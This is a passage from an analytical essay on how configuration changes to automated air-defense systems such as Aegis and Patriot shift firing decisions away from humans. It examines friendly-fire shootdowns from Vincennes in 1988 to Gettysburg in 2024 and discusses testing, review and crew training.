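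Unlike a sight adjustment, some Aegis settings change who decides to fire. Changing Statement B from Auto SM to Auto-Special takes one entry, and afterward the system no longer waits for a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons that can run fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. A new order could change such a weapon's category without anyone touching the software. The directive partly deals with this by requiring the senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless an exemption applies. Reviewers are supposed to judge the weapon by its most automatic mode, whichever mode the crew is using.

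The exemptions, however, depend on how a weapon is used, so a setting can take it outside them. Suppose a captain extends an Auto-Special statement for aircraft from 12 miles to 100. An aircraft at 450 knots needs more than 13 minutes to cover 100 miles. An attack with that much warning is hard to call time-critical, and it's doubtful that a shot at that range is "local defense", though the directive sets no distance for the term. The directive makes the combatant commander, the senior officer for the whole region, responsible for preventing use outside the exemptions without specific approval. But the captain approves the range aboard the ship, and the combatant commander will probably never see it.

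Small changes can have the same effect. If officers lengthen a 12-mile limit by 10 percent ten times, it becomes 12 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 31 miles, though no single step looks substantial. Reviewers would have to compare each version with the originally approved one as well as the previous one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broader view of what needs review, and its 2006 guide to Article 36 includes existing weapons whose function a state has altered. By that standard, the size of a code change does not matter, and a one-word change that removes a human decision seems more significant than a large update to the display.

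*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that targeting software is itself the weapon. Its proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The argument has some force for air defense, where a "hostile" label from another unit's network can satisfy a condition in a ship's statement. The people who run the network can then change what the ship can fire at by changing how the network assigns that label, without altering the launcher or the statement. But the paper also proposes that the directive cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could bring in map displays and intelligence databases, and reviewers with thousands of changes to approve would probably not read any of them carefully.

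A narrower test would be whether a change lets the system fire at something that previously needed a person's decision. Moving a statement to Auto-Special, widening its range or lowering its minimum speed would meet the test, but correcting a misspelled zone name would not. A change that meets the test would not always need approval from lawyers in Washington, but it should at least need approval from someone who did not write it.

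This test is harder to apply than it looks because statements interact. Suppose the software lets the less automatic setting prevail when two statements conflict. A hostile fighter approaching low in the strait matches both statements, so Statement A's Auto SM setting prevails and an officer decides whether to fire. The crew then cuts Statement A's range from 20 miles to 10 to be more cautious about aircraft. Between 12 and 10 miles, the fighter now matches only Statement B, and the system fires without waiting for anyone, although someone reading the edit alone would have classed it as a restriction.

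Each "new or revised operating state" must undergo additional testing at the direction of the Pentagon's operational testing office. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. Read literally, that includes every combination of active statements, and twenty statements have over a million combinations. Testers therefore need some freedom to decide which states to test. Treating each prepared package as one state would be workable.

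Changing how the system switches between packages may require testing the whole system again. With four packages there are 12 possible switches, and adding a fifth raises that to 20. If new software could activate the saturation package automatically when it counted enough missiles, even a familiar package should be tested again, because no person would decide when to use it.

### Different statements for different seas

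A destroyer in the Persian Gulf and one in the Western Pacific might carry different doctrine statements because one would face Iranian missiles and the other Chinese ones. In the Gulf, airliners, patrol aircraft and small boats pass close by, and a ship may be only 20 miles from a hostile coast. A 550-knot missile fired from that distance arrives in 131 seconds. Far out in the Pacific, fewer civilians may be nearby, but the missiles may be faster and come in larger numbers.

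Statement B's minimum speed shows how a setting that suits one theater can be wrong for another. A minimum of 200 knots is lower than necessary where the only threat is fast missiles, but too high to cover propeller-driven attack drones, which fly at roughly 100 knots. Lowering it to 80 would cover the drones, but also light aircraft and helicopters, including the ship's own helicopter if its IFF failed on the way back.

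A ship that sails from one region to the other therefore needs its statements reviewed before it arrives. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for new tests, so a ship may need retesting even if its software and statements have not changed.

### When the rules change overnight

Sometimes a change in the ROE alters what a statement does without any edit to its text. In the strait, the crew labels an aircraft hostile only after judging its intent and warning it. Suppose higher authority declares the neighboring state's air force hostile at midnight. The crew may now apply the label on identity alone, so many more aircraft meet Statement A. If a ceasefire follows a week later, the crew returns to its old practice, but tracks it labeled hostile that morning keep the label until somebody removes it.

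The order of the changes also matters. When rules tighten, it is safest to start with the fastest control, such as a hold order or the fire inhibit switch, so that the crew can correct the labels, zones and packages without risking a shot under the old rules. When rules loosen, it makes sense to load and check the new data first and lift the hold last. Holding fire makes the ship slower to defend itself, so a crew under attack may have to correct the most dangerous settings while the rest stay live.

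### A new coalition partner

If an allied frigate joins the patrol, the destroyer's crew needs the frigate's IFF codes and the routes its helicopters will fly. Radar-based type recognition may need new reference data. The crew can add the frigate to a list of defended assets in moments, but the captain still needs authority for collective self-defense before protecting it.

An ally will have its own rules and perhaps its own view of what a machine may decide. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, lists separate American, British and NATO policy formulations among Australia's partners. Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is similar to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and just as hard to turn into a numerical setting. Two allies with neighboring Patriot batteries could set the minimum display time before automatic fire at 5 and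 20 seconds, and each could believe it had followed its own policy.

Allies that operate Patriot also have different legal duties. Germany and the Netherlands are parties to Additional Protocol I, so a software update that the US Army treats as routine could require an Article 36 review in either country. If one country finishes its review before the other, allied batteries may run different versions side by side.

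Sharing labels can unintentionally remove these differences. Suppose the frigate's navy labels aircraft hostile on weaker evidence than the US Navy does, and the label reaches the destroyer over a data network. Statement A doesn't specify who must assign the label, so the American ship would be applying the ally's criteria, although its captain approved neither those criteria nor the ally's ROE. The crews could prevent this by marking where each label came from, or by treating an ally's "hostile" label as a reason to examine the aircraft more closely.

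In February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen*, part of a European Union mission in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at a Reaper drone that the ship's crew could not identify. Both missiles missed. The drone was flying for the United States, but nobody had reported the allied flight to the crew, and no setting on the frigate could have supplied that information.

### Updates during the Red Sea campaign

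From late 2023 to 2025, American warships in and around the Red Sea defended themselves and merchant shipping against Houthi drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles from Yemen. By January 2025 the Navy had counted nearly 400 munitions fired, including about 160 rounds from ships' guns. The Navy had already revised its Aegis and radar doctrines after a brief series of attacks in 2016. This time crews faced repeated attacks for months, so lessons from one engagement could help them in the next.

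Navy officers have said that ships sent recordings of engagements home, where specialists analyzed them and sent advice on tactics and system settings back to the fleet. They said analysis that once took weeks now took days. They gave few details about which changes went into doctrine statements, radar settings or crew procedures, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether that speed is safe. Crews can safely be told to watch a certain bearing within a day, but a new condition for automatic fire might need more time.

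Engagement recordings are also better evidence for changing sensor and missile settings than for changing the conditions for firing. They show how sensors and missiles performed against real attackers, which years of exercises with slow target drones could not. But analysts who study only the shots will see every drone that a ship nearly missed and very few of the harmless aircraft that it rightly left alone, so they could easily conclude that the conditions for firing should be looser. Looser conditions could lead ships to fire on harmless or friendly aircraft, and the cruiser *Gettysburg* did shoot down an American fighter during this campaign. The same recordings contain the harmless traffic, so analysts who take the time can check a proposed change against it.

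### How long to test a change

CSIS argues for moving quickly because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and the United States can't match that by deliberating. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, grew from a digital map that volunteers drew in 2016, and its developers added functions, including friend-or-foe identification, as units at the front needed them. The paper also calls for analysis after every mission and for the US military to experiment in exercises first. However, a doctrine statement under Auto-Special may leave no time to question an error, as a soldier can with a wrong symbol on a map.

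Before a weapon passes its senior review for fielding, a U.S. Department of Defense directive requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The directive also requires appropriate testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to confirm that critical safety features still work. It does not specify how many days the reprogramming or the testing may take.

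The amount of testing that justifies the delay depends largely on how often the ship is attacked. In a hypothetical case, 1 attack in 200 gets through under the present settings, and a proposed change would cut that to 1 in 400. The change has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that would destroy one friendly aircraft before anyone noticed. Two days of replaying recorded traffic would find 60 percent of such faults, and a week of fuller testing would find 80 percent. The table shows the total expected losses, counting each extra hit on the ship due to the delay and each aircraft destroyed by an undetected fault as one loss.

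| Testing before the change goes live | Expected losses at two attacks a day | Expected losses at one attack every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Two days | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| One week | 0.045 | 0.012 |

At two attacks a day, the two-day test is best, and a week-long test is only slightly better than no test. At one attack every ten days, the week-long test is clearly better. The two tests break even at 0.8 attacks a day, and skipping the test makes sense only above six attacks a day. Nobody has good figures for the chance of a fault or the share of faults a test would find, so a real staff could not calculate its answer this precisely. But the pattern supports using a short, prepared replay test during a campaign and the longer test in quiet periods.

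If the Navy sends a faulty statement to twenty ships on the same day, all twenty have the fault. Sending it to one ship first, with the key off or the statement under Auto SM, would expose the others to less risk while testing continues. Meanwhile, the other ships would have to keep using settings the Navy already knows are flawed, which is easier to accept for a few days than for a month.

Emergency changes also need an end date. A captain who lowers the minimum target speed to meet a wave of drones has a good reason at the time. But the next crew may inherit the setting without knowing why it was changed, in a sea where most things flying at that speed are helicopters.

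## Finding the translation error after a wrong engagement

Tests and reviews miss some faults, and a crew may learn that a setting is wrong only when its system fires at the wrong aircraft. Investigators then have to find where the process failed, because each kind of fault needs a different repair. Rewriting the rules of engagement won't correct a bad speed limit in a table, and neither change will help a crew that misreads its screen.

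One way to find the translation error is to replay the engagement using the true facts about the aircraft and check the rule, the settings, the data and the crew separately.

| Possible fault | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is wrong | A careful officer who knew the true facts and had only the written rule could still have fired | Rewrite the rule |
| The encoding is too broad | The settings pick out the aircraft even with correct data, but a tighter limit would spare it and still catch the real threats | Tighten the limit |
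| A condition is missing | The settings pick out the aircraft even with correct data, and every limit that spares it also spares real threats | Add a condition, or leave the decision to a person |
| The data are stale or absent | The settings give the right answer once the data are complete and current | Reload the data; add an alarm for gaps |
| Two settings conflict | Each setting works as intended alone, and only the combination fires | Block the combination |
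| The crew was mistaken | The settings and the data pointed to the right answer, and the crew fired anyway | Change the training, displays or staffing |

In the strait, for example, a system following Statement B fires at the patrol plane even with perfect data, although the rule does not yet allow a shot. A higher minimum speed would spare the plane, but it would also spare the slow drones. The main fault is therefore that Statement B lacks a condition making the system wait for the warning to run out.

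Several faults can be present at once. Suppose 1 in 100 friendly sorties has a dead transponder, 1 in 100 flies a profile that the software misclassifies as a missile, and crews fire at 9 in 10 of the aircraft with both problems. If the failures are independent, the 41,000 sorties of the first month in Iraq would produce about four wrong shots. Cutting any one of these rates by 90% would reduce that to about 0.4, so each could fairly be called the cause. But a broad criterion in the software endangers every friendly aircraft that matches it, whereas a dead transponder is a danger only to the aircraft carrying it, and only until somebody repairs it.

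### The Tornado, March 2003

Shortly before midnight UTC on March 22, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when an American Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

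The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared on the screen. The object seemed to be coming at the battery. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense.

Patriot's software recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Cove lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things the system analyzed. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles from around the world. The Tornado matched them as it started down toward its base. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that the criteria were so generic that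 many coalition aircraft could have met them.

This is the clearest translation error in the case. The rule allowed the battery to defend itself against an attack, but the settings treated an ordinary descent as an attack. The exact values are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much tighter the criteria could have been without missing Iraq's weapons.

Iraq may have had few anti-radiation missiles. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, describes the area as one where nobody expected them. Ralston's arithmetic shows that when such missiles are rare, most tracks that match the criteria can be false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the criteria match 99 percent of real anti-radiation missiles and 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft, which gives a likelihood ratio of 990. If 1 track in 10,000 is such a missile, a matching track has only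 about a 9 percent chance of being one. A worldwide set of criteria leaves out local information such as how rare the missiles are.

The rules of engagement had a fault too. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its procedures and rules. The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to keep a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile and engaged. Both findings can be true because the rules effectively treated the software's classification as proof of an imminent attack, so a software error gave the crew permission to fire.

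Some of the data were missing as well. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could contact its battalion only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery could still send the encrypted Mode 4 query, and a valid reply would have prevented the classification and the shot. But the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If the fault disabled the whole transponder, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the Tornado. The board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because their absence made an accident more likely.

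The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. The planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions and likely fields of fire. Another procedure covered aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. That suggests another possible setting, a minimum time that the classification had to hold before anyone fired. Twenty seconds would have taken a third of the minute the crew had, which is a serious loss of time if the target is a real missile but a minor one where such missiles are very unlikely.

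### The F/A-18, April 2003

Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed public explanation. John Hawley, the Army psychologist quoted earlier on Patriot training, led the Army's human-factors study of the two shootdowns.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which engineers later traced to interference between radars. The battalion's tactical director, who supervised the batteries' fire, ordered them to "Bring your launchers to ready."

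| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic | No shot | System waits for an operator |
| Automatic | No shot | System fires at a qualifying track |

In semiautomatic mode, the order would only have readied the batteries, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the tactical director meant only to get ready, and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it turned on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

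The fault here was a conflict between settings. Automatic mode suited fast ballistic missiles, and keeping the launchers on standby gave commanders a chance to check the target again before firing. But that safeguard ended as soon as anyone readied the launchers, and one spoken phrase had two meanings depending on a setting the speaker did not have in mind. Requiring a separate operator action to fire once the launchers were ready would have fixed this.

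Central Command's summary of the official investigation describes the track differently. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the air defense headquarters, which then wrongly designated the jet's flight path a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries made the mistake and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details of the violations.

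If the software misclassified a real aircraft as a ballistic missile, its classification criteria are suspect, as they were with the Tornado. If the track was false, tighter criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have helped. A false track has no transponder, so even a working transponder on the jet might not have prevented the shot. Hawley's account explains more of the sequence, but he published it 14 years later, and the full investigation is not public.

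An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the board judged the decision in hindsight and the crews had followed their training.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' engagements, responded by barring them from firing, even in self-defense, unless it specifically approved the shot. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that no American commander can remove a unit's right of self-defense. It was also impractical, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for approval. Hawley concluded that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. The new rule kept crews from firing by mistake, but the false tracks and broad criteria would still be there when their authority to fire was restored.

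### Training and trust in the system

The two shootdowns accounted for 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. They did not surprise Hawley, who had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A senior technician on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

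Patriot inherited the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s defense against Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to work at the edge of space, in a war where almost any error would have been tolerable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley recalls that the Army first told units not to use automatic mode, though the 1987 manual already described it as the preferred mode. After units used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army became overconfident. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

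The training also had the wrong focus. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that the officers controlling Patriot's fire had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had withered. Crews learned to complete fixed drills correctly but had much less practice at deciding whether the system was wrong.

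A person at the console may add little protection. If a crew approves 99 percent of the system's correct classifications and 99 percent of its wrong ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worthless as evidence. Approval is useful only if the crew rejects wrong classifications more often than correct ones, which requires another source of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. It had only a radio relay for communications, and its IFF query had gone unanswered. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

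Hawley thinks even good training has limits, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of engagement decisions, but Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

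According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticized the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. Hawley's work suggests that a bigger role for operators would help only if they also got the time, information and practice to use it.

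He does not oppose automatic fire in every case. A large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on checking each shot, so distrusting the system can be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

### Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and the crew of the Vincennes mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

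The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. The airliner was climbing inside its assigned air route and answering IFF in Mode 3, which airliners use. But people in the ship's combat information center reported that it was descending toward them, and one operator reported a military IFF reply. The investigators thought this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had not moved the IFF query's range setting to follow the airliner. The crew radioed warnings and got no answer, and the captain authorized two missiles.

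Under the scheme above, this was mainly a crew mistake. The correct altitude was available, but operators had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The unmoved range setting also shows that a working instrument can produce bad data when it is pointed at the wrong place. The rule allowed force against hostile intent, which the captain honestly believed he was facing.

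Scharre argues that Aegis would not have fired at the airliner under well-written doctrine statements. The two statements for the invented strait support his claim, but small changes to them would have changed the result.

| Statement | Result for Flight 655 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: Auto SM for hostile aircraft outside the airliner route | No shot | The airliner was inside its route |
| B: Auto-Special for low, fast tracks | No shot | The airliner was above 10,000 feet |
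| C: Auto-Special for any track with a hostile label within 20 miles | Shot, if the crew had entered that label | The system would have acted on the crew's error |
| D: Auto-Special for a track that leaves Bandar Abbas, closes on the ship and gives no encrypted reply | Shot | The airliner met every condition |

A captain worried about F-14s could have had sensible reasons for writing Statement D. Adding "descending" to it would have spared Flight 655, because the system would have checked that condition against its own altitude readings instead of a sailor's report. But the change would also have spared a fighter that climbed before attacking. Excluding the air route would likewise have spared an attacker flying along it.

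Scharre's claim therefore holds for statements that rely on measured facts that distinguish airliners from attackers, but not for those that rely on a label the crew has already got wrong. It is also easy to judge whether a statement was "well-written" once everyone knows which aircraft was in the air. The case is fairly strong evidence that returning the decision to a person is not automatically safer.

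### Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake with friendly aircraft. Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second missed another jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Hours earlier, American strikes on Yemen had provoked a wave of real missiles and drones.

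The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The public accounts of it allow a rough division between settings, equipment and crew.

| Part | What is established | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The ship had labeled the jets "unknown", and the captain decided to fire | Which doctrine statements were active, and whether they influenced the decision |
| Equipment | IFF and Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had failed repeatedly | Exactly which messages failed to reach the operators for these two jets |
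| Crew | The watch believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, and that friendly aircraft had already landed | How much each person knew, because of the redactions |

The officers aboard made the decision within about two minutes. According to Shukla's reconstruction, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 11:23 p.m. UTC and announced by voice message a minute later that it was engaging. It fired the second missile about 40 seconds after the first. The leading jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was set up to land.

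Nothing made public suggests that an Auto-Special statement launched these missiles, and an automated statement would not necessarily have done better. A jet just below 2,000 feet at 300 knots fits Statement B's altitude and speed limits, so the system would have fired under Statement B if the jet had been close enough and pointed at the cruiser. It would not have fired if the minimum speed had been 500 knots. Whether a setting would have prevented or caused this accident depends on which threats its author had in mind.

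Shukla reports that the watch officer's log showed an average of 11 failures a day in Mode 5, the encrypted IFF, during the previous week. There were five more in the last five hours, and nobody reported them to the strike group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

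These failures changed the meaning of an unanswered query. Suppose 98 percent of friendly aircraft answer a working IFF system, enemies never do, and the ship's own equipment fails a share *f* of the time. The likelihood ratio for silence is then

1 / [1 − 0.98 × (1 − f)]

The ratio is 50 with perfect equipment and about 2 with equipment that fails half the time. If an officer thought there was a 10 percent chance that a track was hostile, an unanswered query would raise that to 85 percent with perfect equipment but only 18 percent with the faulty equipment. The Gettysburg's failure rate at the moment of firing is not public, but a crew that wrongly believed its IFF was working would have been far too confident that a silent track was hostile.

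Software that nobody aboard could change contributed to this. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked alongside Aegis existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. According to TWZ, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more specific but unofficial explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out. In his account, Aegis automatically sends a last Mode 5 query before a shot and will not fire if it gets a valid reply. Three types of message, including Mode 5 replies, were getting stuck in the ship's software. The last check would then have treated a stuck reply as no reply. Patriot had the same weakness in 1987, when its default was to continue an engagement if the IFF equipment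 was not working. The opposite default would block every shot during an IFF failure, which would leave a ship defenseless in a raid. With a warning that the check had not worked, the captain would at least have known that the lack of a reply meant little.

Eyer also writes that the ships' orders that night were to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly", which in effect meant weapons free. If so, the "unknown" label gave the jets no protection. The rule was defensible during a missile attack, but it depended on equipment that could identify friends. Nobody appears to have reconsidered the rule when that equipment began to fail.

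The investigators put the most blame on people. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to the ship, and found that others in the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

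The Gettysburg was poorly prepared. It had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strike. According to Shukla, its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but not the plan for the defending fighters or the zones in which ships and aircraft would share the fighting. Both were theater data that should have shaped the ship's tactical picture before any track appeared.

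The strike group also used "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. This is much like Auto-Special, with an officer in place of the software, and it fails the same way if the superior is slow. A pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer overseeing the battle for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, far longer than the 40 seconds between the two launches.

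The Gettysburg case therefore involved a crew mistake, missing data and a software fault, but no proven translation error in the ship's doctrine statements, although the redacted pages could contain evidence of one.

### Two incidents from 2026

In March 2026, during the first days of the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* looked for an explanation in Patriot's software, but acknowledged that it was unclear why a program meant to spare American jets would mistake one for a ballistic missile. That is a reason to investigate the software but not evidence that it was at fault, because missing IFF codes, an outdated flight plan or an operator's decision could have led to the same outcome.

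On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. The pilot ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A full investigation is under way. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" as the official term, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The new term fits all six faults in the table equally well, so it doesn't help identify whether a rule, a setting, a sensor or a pilot failed.

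### Whether the person still has control

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that these accidents are part of a longer trend. They studied 28 air defense systems and concluded that decades of added automation had reduced many operators to a minimal role in specific targeting decisions. An operator may have the authority to approve or stop a shot but not understand how the system chose the target, know enough about what else is happening, or have enough time to question the choice. Because governments have accepted this for years, Bode and Watts fear that it is becoming the standard for human control of weapons.

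The Tornado shootdown fits their argument closely. A person launched the missile, but the crew could not see how broad the criteria were, had little outside information and had about a minute to decide. Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons would require a human to press the button, but that requirement would have changed nothing in this case.

The Aegis system is the best evidence that crews can keep control of an automated weapon. Aegis crews write and test their own doctrine statements, choose which threats deserve automatic fire, and can use a key to keep missiles from launching. In Scharre's account, the sailors watched every automatic shot closely, and automation had not made them passive. A captain who sets the conditions for firing before an engagement exercises control, even if no one has time to exercise much during it.

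The two Aegis shootdowns complicate both positions. The Vincennes crew overlooked correct data from the machine, so too much trust in automation cannot explain the main error. The Gettysburg shootdown fits Bode and Watts better, because the captain made the decision himself but relied on a picture that was missing friendly aircraft and a watch team that did not know why. Aegis crews may well keep more control than Patriot crews did in 2003, but that control requires regular practice with the rest of the force and accurate knowledge of which equipment is broken, and the Gettysburg crew had neither that night.
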